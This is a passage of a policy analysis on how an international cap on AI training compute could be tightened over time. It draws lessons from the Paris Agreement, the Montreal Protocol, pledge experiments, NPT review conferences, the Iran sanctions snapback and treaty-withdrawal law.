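Arms negotiators usually needed a new treaty for each round of cuts, but two environmental agreements included procedures for tightening them later. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015), each state sets its own target and should raise it every five years. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), the parties can speed up cuts in any chemical already on the treaty's list, and the new schedule binds every party. They have done this repeatedly and have almost eliminated the most damaging chemicals. Paris pledges have improved far more slowly than the agreement's goal requires.

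### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to keep global warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, but each government writes its own emissions pledge. It must replace that pledge with a stronger one every five years. The parties review their collective progress two years before each new round of pledges, and first did so in 2023. Experts check each government's reports, but nobody can change another state's pledge or penalise a state for missing its own.

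Many governments have not kept to this cycle. More than half of the pledges updated by the 2021 Glasgow climate conference were no stronger than the ones they replaced. Only 13 parties met the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges. By the end of September, 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced new targets (Health Policy Watch, *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*). By August 2026, the United Nations had pledges from 154 countries, covering 71% of global emissions (Muser Press, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, 2026).

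The UN's annual Emissions Gap Report estimates how much the world will warm by 2100. The first pledges, in 2015, pointed to 3–3.5°C. After the second round, in 2021, the estimate was about 2.7°C. The third round has changed it little:

| Year of report | Warming if states keep their pledges | Warming under current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

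New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025, and UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) warned that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel another 0.1°C. The 2026 figures come from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. It concludes that progress has essentially stalled for five years.

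The 2026 UN report projects that current policies would lead to 0.2°C more warming than countries' pledges would. Even if countries met those pledges, warming would exceed 2°C by 0.6°C, so the weakness of the pledges is a bigger problem than the failure to meet them. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that fully implementing the pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, while the most ambitious pathway still available requires a 45% cut. Even a pathway that only keeps warming below 2°C requires a 24% cut.

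Supporters of Paris can reply that it changed what governments and investors expected. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. The UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) adds that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, that fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecast, and that climate policies have measurably reduced emissions. A government's promise to cut emissions also gives companies a reason to invest in cleaner technology, which makes its next pledge cheaper to keep.

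It is hard to tell how much of this progress the Paris Agreement caused, partly because solar panels were already getting cheaper before 2015. But the fall in projected warming from above 3°C is large enough to suggest that the agreement helped. An AI agreement built on voluntary pledges might similarly slow the growth of training runs without stopping capabilities from rising.

### Testing pledges in the laboratory

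Experiments can compare groups that differ only in the rules they follow. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested the Paris approach on 195 students in Germany, split into 39 groups of five. Each student had 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and each chip contributed earned every group member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, each extra chip lowered the chance of that loss by two percentage points.

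An expensive chip above the threshold therefore cost its owner €1 and earned the owner only about €0.45, of which €0.40 came from the lower risk. It was worth about €2.25 to the group. Each member gained by holding back, although all five would have been better off if everyone had contributed everything.

The students agreed on a group target, announced individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. The pledges were not binding. In three of the four versions, the students also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contributions or at the end. The grades did not affect the payouts.

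Grading led groups to set higher targets and pledge more, but it had little effect on what they contributed. Contributions rose most when students gave grades at the end. They were 19% higher than with no grading, which cut the average risk of the loss from 84% to 62%. That difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual tests. On average, groups in all four versions pledged less than their target and contributed less than they pledged.

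Only 11 groups contributed at least 75 chips, enough for a better than even chance of avoiding the loss. Almost all of their members contributed heavily in the first stage. In the six groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer, one or two early free riders often led the others to contribute less as well. A compute agreement could start to break down in the same way if one major power visibly missed its first cut.

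A newer experiment shows how states could keep their promises without reducing emissions. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, put 371 people in Singapore into groups of three. Participants earned more by producing more, but the group's total production raised everyone's risk of losing that round's income. They could pledge to limit their production, vote on the pledges and then choose whether to join the agreement.

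Without fines or peer ratings, 85% joined and 90% of production decisions complied with the pledges. But only a third of the pledges were below what the person had been producing before. Average production was 23.6 units, almost the same as the 23.5 in groups without pledges, while 19.2 would have been best for the group. Fines for exceeding a pledge raised compliance to 98%, but the share of ambitious pledges fell to 19% and production did not fall. Governments that could choose their own compute caps might likewise set them above what their companies planned to use and then comply fully.

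### What a ratchet did to the first offer

The Paris Agreement has a ratchet in principle, since each pledge should go further than the last. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, tested a strict version on 368 people in groups of four. In each of five rounds, participants received 100 units and chose how many to put into a common fund. Every member then received half a unit for each unit in the fund. Under the ratchet, nobody could contribute less than in the previous round. Some groups made one decision per round, while others could add to their contributions in five steps.

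| Rules | First round | Last round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

People started cautiously under the ratchet because they could not cut back if others took advantage of them. Their contributions rose later, but only enough to match the average without a ratchet. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2021) reported an earlier experiment in which the later increases did not make up for the low start.

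This could be a serious problem for a falling cap, because a state that expects the cap only to tighten has a reason to insist on a high starting number. Later cuts would not undo the damage, since companies would keep the models they had trained while the cap was high. Unlike the participants, states could protect themselves by leaving the treaty if others cheated.

Smaller steps helped much more than the ratchet. Allowing five decisions per round nearly doubled average contributions, because people could risk a little and see what others did before adding more. This suggests quarterly cuts might work better than annual ones. But a state might win a permanent advantage in AI by defecting, which nobody in the experiment could do. The earlier model included that possibility, and in it, splitting a large cut into smaller ones did not help when they came in quick succession.

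Negotiating a single number for everyone also got more from participants. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) describes an experiment in which groups of four people with unequal resources could join talks about contributing to a shared project. When the experimenters enforced the agreements, groups that let each member choose a commitment contributed 45% of the ideal amount. Groups that had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person contributed 48%. Groups that set one minimum for all participants, equal to the lowest number any of them proposed, contributed 83%.

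The common minimum worked well because a student who offered more also committed everyone else to more. Groups that tried to tailor the amounts reached agreement only 43% of the time. This is a point in favour of a single limit on the size of training runs, which resembles the common minimum, over separate national quotas, which resemble the tailored amounts. However, the students were much closer to equal than the United States and China are in compute.

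### How the ozone treaty tightens

The Montreal Protocol sets common dates instead of relying on national pledges, and Article 2 lets the parties move those dates forward through an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries. The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, which gave the biggest users more weight.

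An adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification by national parliaments. A government that objects to the new date can opt out only by leaving the treaty. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have made some governments more willing to compromise.

The main adjustments were large:

| Meeting | Tightening |
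|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Rich countries to end use of CFCs by 2000, instead of halving it by 1998 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Their deadline for CFCs moved to 1996, and for halons (used in fire extinguishers) from 2000 to 1994 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Their deadline for methyl bromide, a pesticide, moved from 2010 to 2005 |
| Montreal, 2007 | Deadline for HCFCs moved from 2030 to 2020 in rich countries and from 2040 to 2030 in developing ones |

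Some exemptions remained, such as CFCs for asthma inhalers and small amounts of HCFCs for servicing old equipment. Developing countries generally had about ten more years than rich ones to phase out a chemical. World production and use of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by about 98% since 1990, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040. Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

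An adjustment can only change the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under the same rules, parties to a compute treaty could lower the training cap by adjustment. But if developers found a way to get dangerous capabilities from a use of compute that the treaty did not limit, the parties would need an amendment to cover it. A state that benefited from the new method could refuse to ratify.

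### The Kigali timetable

In October 2016 the parties used an amendment to add HFCs, which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett and Dannenberg had recommended such a deal a few months earlier as a complement to Paris. The Kigali Amendment gave four groups of countries different baselines and timetables:

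| Group | Baseline years | Freeze or first cut | Final cut from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 85% in 2036 |
| China and most developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf Arab states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% in 2047 |

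A country's baseline is its average use of HFCs in those years plus part of its old HCFC allowance. That part is 15% for most rich countries, 25% for the Russian group and 65% for developing countries, many of which were still switching from HCFCs to HFCs. The late dates helped hot, fast-growing countries accept the deal, because most of their people did not yet own an air conditioner.

A baseline set in future years can reward a country for using more of the chemical during those years. If India raised its average use by 10 units in 2024–2026, it could use 10 more units a year during the freeze and 1.5 more a year after the final cut. A late entrant to a compute agreement would have the same incentive to buy chips if its quota depended on its future stock. A baseline from before the negotiations would remove that incentive but leave the late entrant with the small quota it objects to.

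Different timetables are also much riskier for AI. India's freeze comes nine years after rich countries made their first cut, which adds somewhat to global warming. With a compute cap, a single large training run in a country on a slower timetable could produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent, and companies elsewhere might move their training there. If most countries' cap fell by two-thirds each year while one country's stayed fixed, that country's limit would be almost 20,000 times everyone else's after nine years. MIRI's suggestion of a slower timetable for developing countries would therefore be safe only if the delay were short or those countries had few chips.

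### Does compute meet Montreal's conditions?

Substitutes made each cut in ozone-depleting chemicals easier. People wanted refrigerators and spray cans that worked, and did not care which chemicals were inside. DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Compute has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital, for example, may be able to use an existing model or a small specialised one. But a company that wants a more capable general model has no harmless alternative, because advocates of the cap fear the capability itself. Innovation helped the ozone negotiators cut faster, but in AI, better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, so the cap has to keep falling.

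Compute best meets the condition of having few producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer firms control the supply of advanced chips. Governments can therefore limit new chips at the factory, as they did with CFCs. But a chip works for years after it is sold, so closing the factories would not stop owners from using existing chips for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would also have to monitor data centres.

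Trade restrictions gave outsiders a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs from states outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. The parties also restricted imports of goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. These rules worked because the original members included most of the large markets and producers, so a country that stayed out lost customers and supplies.

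A compute agreement could deny chips to countries outside it, as MIRI proposes, but trade in AI itself would be harder to control. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators, but a foreign company can sell access to its model over the internet, and anyone with a copy can run it. Member countries could punish firms that bought such services, though they would catch fewer violations than customs officers do at ports.

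Money from the Multilateral Fund helped too, but compute meets that condition only for poorer late entrants.

The ozone cuts also cost little relative to their benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that following the protocol's limits would cost the country about $21 billion, and that the United States would gain more than $1.3 trillion even if it acted alone, mainly from fewer cancer deaths. Washington could therefore find the cuts worthwhile without trusting other countries to keep their promises. Few governments expect to gain from limiting AI alone, and in the model by Roussel and colleagues a state must fear catastrophe far more to pause alone than to join a mutual pause.

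The adjustment rule would be easier to copy than these conditions, but it would be too slow as it stands. Governments must see a proposed ozone adjustment six months before the meeting, and it takes effect at least six months afterwards. In that year, better algorithms could make a compute cap three times looser. Negotiators would need much shorter waiting periods, or a starting cap no more than a third of the level they considered safe.

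## Could a state block or delay the next reduction?

If each reduction needs the consent of both the United States and China, either could delay it for years without breaking any rule. A state's gain from refusing depends on what happens to the cap when a review ends without agreement. If the cap stays where it is, a state that wants a delay only has to wait, but if the cap falls unless both states agree to stop it, that state needs its rival's consent.

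### One deadlock under two rules

Suppose states A and B have a cap of 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples over the next year. B wants to cut the cap to a third, which would hold capability constant. A wants to keep the cap unchanged because its companies have idle chips. A year's delay is worth $10 billion to A, while B values the added risk to itself at $15 billion. They negotiate all year without agreeing.

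| | Cap stays unless both agree to cut it | Cap falls to a third unless both agree to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap after a year | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| What it buys, in FLOP at signing-year efficiency | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Who needs the other's consent | B | A |
| Result for A | Gains $10 billion | No change |
| Result for B | Loses $15 billion | No change |

The cut would happen under either rule if A and B could strike a bargain, because it matters more to B than the delay does to A. If the cap stays put by default, B has to give A $10–15 billion in money or concessions for its consent. If the cap falls by default, B gets the cut without paying, because A would not pay the $15 billion B would want for waiting. When talks fail, the default determines the level of the cap.

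Waiting also makes the next cut larger. After one year of deadlock, the parties must cut the cap by two-thirds to get back to the original capability, and after two years, by eight-ninths. A government that balked at the smaller cut is unlikely to accept the larger one.

Either power might prefer to delay the next reduction. A cut would idle more hardware in the United States, and a country whose models are behind could catch up sooner if the cap stayed the same.

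A falling default has its own risk. If efficiency did not improve at all that year, the automatic cut would remove two-thirds of the compute that A could usefully put into a training run, with no gain in safety. B could then demand concessions from A in return for agreeing to stop the cut.

### The veto in the MIRI draft

Miotti and Wasil's treaty has no default rule for when states cannot agree on the next reduction, and Plan A has no procedure for deciding on reductions. Under the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, "the proposed changes are not adopted" if the Executive Council cannot reach consensus, which favours a state that wants to wait. The technical body may propose new thresholds, but the United States and China can each veto them.

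The Director-General, who runs the technical body, can change the FLOP thresholds without waiting for the Council if delay would endanger security. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, and either power can block approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If somebody found a new method that saved as much computation, the Director-General could lower the cap from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP the same day, but it would return to 10^24 after 30 days if either power refused.

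The Director-General also depends on both powers for the job. The Council fills the post by consensus for a four-year term, which it can renew once, so anyone who wants a second term has a reason not to anger Washington or Beijing. If the two cannot agree on a successor, the post could fall vacant, and the draft names nobody else who can make emergency changes. The United States similarly blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases after December 2019.

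Scher and colleagues argue that consensus makes the agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds or weaken provisions". Consensus does protect the number written in the treaty, since an American president who wanted to raise the cap to 10^25 would need China's consent. But either country could use the same veto to block a cut. A power that blocked every change for three years would get the equivalent of a 27-fold increase in the cap, which its rival would never have approved.

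The draft's restrictions on research are meant to limit this problem. If they held efficiency gains to 20% a year, three years of deadlock would loosen the cap by a factor of only 1.7. The damage from a veto therefore depends on how well the restrictions work, and either power can also veto changes to what they cover.

But supervised training runs, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, cannot go ahead unless both American and Chinese inspectors consent. If China vetoed a cut to 3.3 × 10^23, American inspectors could refuse every Chinese run above that size, and Chinese inspectors could do the same in America. Each side can therefore impose a lower cap on the other without a vote. Supervised runs may also use only training methods on an approved list, and either country can keep a new method off it.

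This protection doesn't extend to runs below 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year, then in a little over four years an unmonitored run of that size could match one the agreement banned at signing. The parties would have to lower that threshold too, and either could refuse.

The draft has the advantage of giving few states a veto. Other members can recommend amendments, but only the Council decides. If each Council member had a 90% chance of accepting a particular cut, independently of the others, a Council of two would adopt it 81% of the time, a Council of five 59% and a Council of ten 35%. Expanding the Council would make the agreement more representative but harder to tighten.

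### Stalling without a veto

A government that wants a delay may not need its veto. It could agree that the cap should fall but dispute the measurements. If one side estimates that efficiency doubles each year and the other that it triples, their proposed caps after three years would be 1.25 × 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^22. Honest experts disagree by at least that much, so a request for another study would sound reasonable, and the rival would struggle to prove bad faith.

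A state could also withhold data. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would judge progress partly by testing newly trained models, and it could forbid a supervised run if the developer did not give it enough access to the training data. But that threat would not apply to a state that kept quiet about a method its researchers had not yet used in a large run. Iran has shown how much a state can hide from inspectors already in the country. France told the Security Council in September 2025 that Iranian restrictions had left inspectors without continuous knowledge of large parts of the nuclear programme, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

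A state could also link the cut to another dispute. Beijing might refuse to discuss the cap until Washington cancelled an arms sale to Taiwan, and Washington might bring up Chinese subsidies or cyberattacks.

### Three failed reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues concede the interval may need to be shorter. They cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a precedent. Its 191 parties have never amended it, but they meet every five years to seek consensus on further steps. The parties last agreed on a substantive text in 2010.

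Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue deadlocked each of the 2015, 2022 and 2026 review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The 2026 conference failed over Iran.

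The 2026 conference lasted four weeks, and its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four versions of the final text. Early drafts mentioned no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs. The last draft mentioned none of these, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Viet also weakened a duty on nuclear-armed states to report on their own progress: earlier drafts required them to join an interactive session in every review cycle, while the last asked for a private session in the next cycle only. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, reports that many non-nuclear states suspected heavy lobbying by the nuclear powers. States that dislike a proposed cut in compute could weaken it in the same way before anybody voted.

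Even the weakened text failed. The United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that Viet had dropped a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet could have put the text to the conference and forced the objectors to block it in public, but chose not to. The United States then tried to get the paragraphs on improving future reviews adopted as a separate decision, but Russia and China opposed this and it failed. A proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold the next conference in 2030 instead of 2031 also failed.

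These failures show how easily one dispute can block agreement on everything else, but they are weaker evidence of deliberate stalling. Iran's nuclear programme is a legitimate NPT issue, and the American delegate said that Washington had been ready to accept the final draft. Still, the nuclear powers left without new disarmament commitments. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the nuclear powers' intransigence for the fact that even the draft lacked meaningful new steps.

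Two powers should find it easier to agree than the 191 parties to the NPT. They would also have more at stake, because the cap would loosen immediately if a compute review failed, whereas existing NPT obligations stay in force after a failed review. A state worried about a looser cap would therefore be under pressure to make concessions, while a rival that wanted one would benefit from refusing to agree. Negotiators could at least require each power to vote openly on every proposed cut and publish its reasons for any refusal.

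### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used the opposite default. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore made the return automatic, in a procedure known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, and the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Britain, France and the United States could each veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to block the sanctions.

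The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported that Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, two great powers, Russia and China, proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions then returned by default on the evening of 27 September.

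But Russia did not accept the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", its delegate told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran called the move null and void. Sanctions can still do harm when some countries ignore them, because others enforce them. A lower compute cap would depend far more on the objecting state, whose own officials would have to stop its companies from training above it.

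An automatic rule also invites arguments about who may trigger it. In 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to start the snapback, and most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt. The sanctions later returned, but they did not make Iran cooperate. Eight months after their return, the United States was still complaining at the NPT conference that Iran denied inspectors access.

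### Would great powers accept an automatic cut?

In 2015 Russia and China gave up their veto over restoring UN sanctions on Iran. An automatic cut in compute would bind the United States and China themselves, but they might still accept one if they knew the numbers in advance. START I's limits fell on fixed dates without another vote, and the US Senate could read the whole schedule before approving it. With a formula tied to future algorithms, senators would have to approve limits that nobody could yet calculate.

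A veto may therefore be necessary to get both powers to join, much as it was for the United States and the Soviet Union when they helped to found the United Nations. The veto would also protect them from a cut based on a faulty measurement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. He would let a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing a compute cap and judge whether they had been met, but only the parties could adopt the conditions.

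Finke's default would favour a stalling state even more. The agreement would end after five years unless the parties accepted conditions for relaxing the cap or extended the agreement for two more years, so a state that wanted no cap could wait for it to expire. Finke recognises that a fixed end date could give lobbyists a target and developers time to prepare for a burst of training.

Negotiators could combine a veto with a modest automatic cut. For example, the treaty could halve the cap each year unless both powers agreed to postpone the cut, and allow either power to veto faster cuts. Legislatures would know the scheduled limits before they ratified: 5 × 10^23 after one year, 2.5 × 10^23 after two and 1.25 × 10^23 after three. If efficiency tripled each year and the powers made no further agreement, the cap would in effect loosen by a factor of 3.4 over the three years, compared with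 27 if it stayed fixed. If efficiency rose more slowly than expected, the automatic cuts might go too deep, and a power that wanted to postpone one would have to persuade its rival.

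## Would states leave, or rush to train, before the cap falls?

A government that cannot veto a cut or persuade its rival to postpone it can still avoid it by leaving the agreement. Most treaties allow withdrawal after several months' notice. Before the cut takes effect, companies can train the largest models the old limit allows. There are few clear examples of states leaving a treaty because a stricter limit was coming, but few treaties have had binding limits that kept falling.

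### The right to leave

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, used this wording, and the MIRI draft copies it. A withdrawing state may have to give its reasons but does not have to convince anyone. The lawyer Abram Chayes pointed out in 1972 that such clauses leave all these judgements to "the unilateral decision of the withdrawing party" (cited in Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). A government could therefore call the next cut in the cap an extraordinary event and withdraw.

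According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), treaties usually require six or twelve months' notice before a state can withdraw. Some arms treaties, including the NPT and New START, require only three months.

States want withdrawal clauses because they cannot foresee how a treaty will affect them. A country outside a compute agreement might make a breakthrough, or a member might suspect cheating that inspectors could not prove. Helfer compares the right to leave to an insurance policy, but more than half the security agreements in a sample he cites had no withdrawal clause. The presumption in treaty law is then that members may not leave. Indonesia still left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies had earlier left the World Health Organization. They all came back within a few years, but a state might need only that long outside a compute agreement to do the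 training that the cap prohibited.

The United States can leave treaties easily enough that its partners might worry. Galbraith (2018) observes that American presidents can withdraw from most major agreements, although they had seldom done so by 2018.

### Easy exit and deep promises

An easy exit should attract more members and let them promise more, because each knows it can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also weakens those promises, because a member can leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Even members that want to stay will put less effort into an agreement they expect others to abandon. Helfer concludes that negotiators must make exit hard enough to deter opportunists, but not so hard that states cheat or refuse to join. Under a compute cap, a state that expected its rival to leave might keep its surplus chips ready for use rather than sell or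 dismantle them.

Negotiators seem to adjust exit terms to the problem a treaty faces. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70% of the sampled agreements have withdrawal clauses, whose details help to prevent opportunism. According to Helfer's summary of Koremenos's findings in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), notice periods tend to be longer where members are tempted to break the rules. Treaties that face a commitment problem more often have a waiting period, which bars anyone from leaving for the first few years. A falling cap has both problems, so by this pattern it should have a waiting period followed by a long notice period.

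Long notice periods for withdrawal may not deter states from signing an agreement. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, examined 619 environmental agreements, mainly over the years 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods. Such agreements were rare, and states also favoured whatever type of clause they had signed before, so the finding is only suggestive. But it makes sense if governments worry more about other states leaving than about being unable to leave quickly themselves. China might well prefer a long notice period if it expected the United States to be the one to leave.

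States occasionally leave treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though about 96% of the treaties had never lost a member. The diplomatic penalty looks modest and would do little to deter a government that hoped to win a race to superintelligence. Averell Schmidt found that over the seven years after an exit, the treaty's other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that had left.

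### A year's notice and a cut in 18 months

Whether a state can lawfully avoid an announced cut by leaving depends on how much warning it gets before the cut and how much notice it must give before leaving. The table compares the 12 months' notice in the MIRI draft with the four months that Finke recommends.

| Time from announcement to cut | With 12 months' notice | With 4 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
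| None | Must obey the lower cap for 12 months | Must obey it for 4 months |
| 6 months | Must obey it for 6 months | Escapes, with 2 months to decide |
| 18 months | Escapes, with 6 months to decide | Escapes, with 14 months to decide |
| 4 years | Escapes, with 3 years to decide | Escapes, with 3 years and 8 months to decide |

Warning chip owners well in advance is meant to limit their losses, but four years' warning would also give their government three years to decide whether to leave. The parties could have both the long warning and a binding cut only if withdrawal took more than four years, or if nobody could leave until after the cut.

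Frequent cuts also make it harder for a state to avoid them by withdrawing. Suppose withdrawal takes 12 months and a state gives notice on the day of a cut. If the cap falls once a year, the state can leave in time to avoid the next cut. If the cap falls every three months, the state must comply with three more cuts before it can leave.

If the United States and China could each veto every cut, neither would need to leave the agreement to avoid a new one, though a government might have to leave to escape a cut its predecessor had accepted. Leaving matters more for states without a veto, and for the United States and China if the cap falls automatically.

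Leaving lawfully would also give a state little head start if its rival soon did the same. If the United States gave a year's notice on 1 January and China followed on 1 February, the United States would be free of the cap only a month before China. A state that wanted a longer lead would do better to cheat in secret. But a departing state could use the notice year to prepare. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the state could have a new one ready on the day its obligations ended.

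### Training before the deadline

Companies can gain by training models before a cut, even if their government stays in the agreement, because most proposals let them keep the models they already have. The biggest rush would probably come before the first cap took effect. If governments announced a cap of 10^24 FLOP a year in advance, a company with 100,000 H100s running at peak speed could finish two or three training runs of 10^27 FLOP each before the cap began. If later cuts then held the capability of new models constant, nobody could lawfully train a model to match those.

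Governments have rushed to test or build weapons before arms limits took effect. In August 1958 the United States offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October, then carried out 37 in the seven weeks before that date. The Soviet Union was testing too. In 1921 Japan hurried to complete the battleship *Mutsu* a few weeks before the Washington naval conference. The American proposal listed it for scrapping as unfinished, but Japan refused to give it up. To restore the balance, the conference let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, so all three navies ended up with a larger number of modern ships than the original plan allowed.

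Later cuts would cause smaller rushes, whose size depends on how often the cap falls. Suppose efficiency triples each year, and the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls to a third of its level on each anniversary. The day before the first cut, a run at the limit achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. The day after, it achieves only what 10^24 FLOP would have. This repeats every year, so a cap meant to hold capability constant lets any developer who waits until the day before a cut use three times the intended effective compute.

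| How often the cap falls | Effective compute just before a cut, compared with signing |
|---|---|
| Yearly | 3.0 times |
| Quarterly | 1.32 times |
| Monthly | 1.10 times |

Monthly cuts would nearly remove the reward for waiting. A fixed formula would make them easy to administer, but they would be unworkable if states had to negotiate each one.

States might also rush to buy chips, particularly if an agreement based quotas on existing stocks or restricted new sales. The extra chips would help a state that later wanted to leave the agreement, and their owners would have more to lose from each cut in the cap.

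The simplest way to prevent a rush is to backdate the limit to cover any model whose training began after the governments announced their talks. Companies would then gain nothing by hurrying, provided inspectors could establish when a run began. Governments could also stop large runs while they negotiated. The MIRI draft would let either power's inspectors refuse a burst of supervised runs just before a cut.

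### Why states have left

Of the best-known treaty withdrawals of recent decades, only Canada's was closely tied to a numerical target the country was about to miss.

| Withdrawal | Notice given | Took effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, NPT | March 1993, then January 2003 | 2003, disputed | Inspections and hostility with the United States |
| United States, ABM Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | Wanted missile defences |
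| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | December 2011 | December 2012 | Cost of missing its emissions target |
| United States, INF Treaty | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russian violations, and Chinese missiles outside the treaty |
| United States, Paris Agreement | November 2019, then January 2025 | November 2020, then January 2026 | Cost, and a president opposed to the agreement |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine ban | June 2025 | December 2025 | Threat from Russia |
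| Finland and Poland, landmine ban | July and August 2025 | January and February 2026 | Threat from Russia |

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to keep its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6% below their 1990 level. Its emissions were well above that level, and the government said that buying enough foreign credits to comply would cost about C$14 billion. A state that missed its target was also supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next round. Canada, which had already refused a target for the next round, gave the required year's notice and left two weeks before the first round ended. By leaving, it mainly escaped an old limit it had failed to meet, though the penalty would have made any later limit stricter. A two-year notice period would have kept Canada in the protocol past the end of the round.

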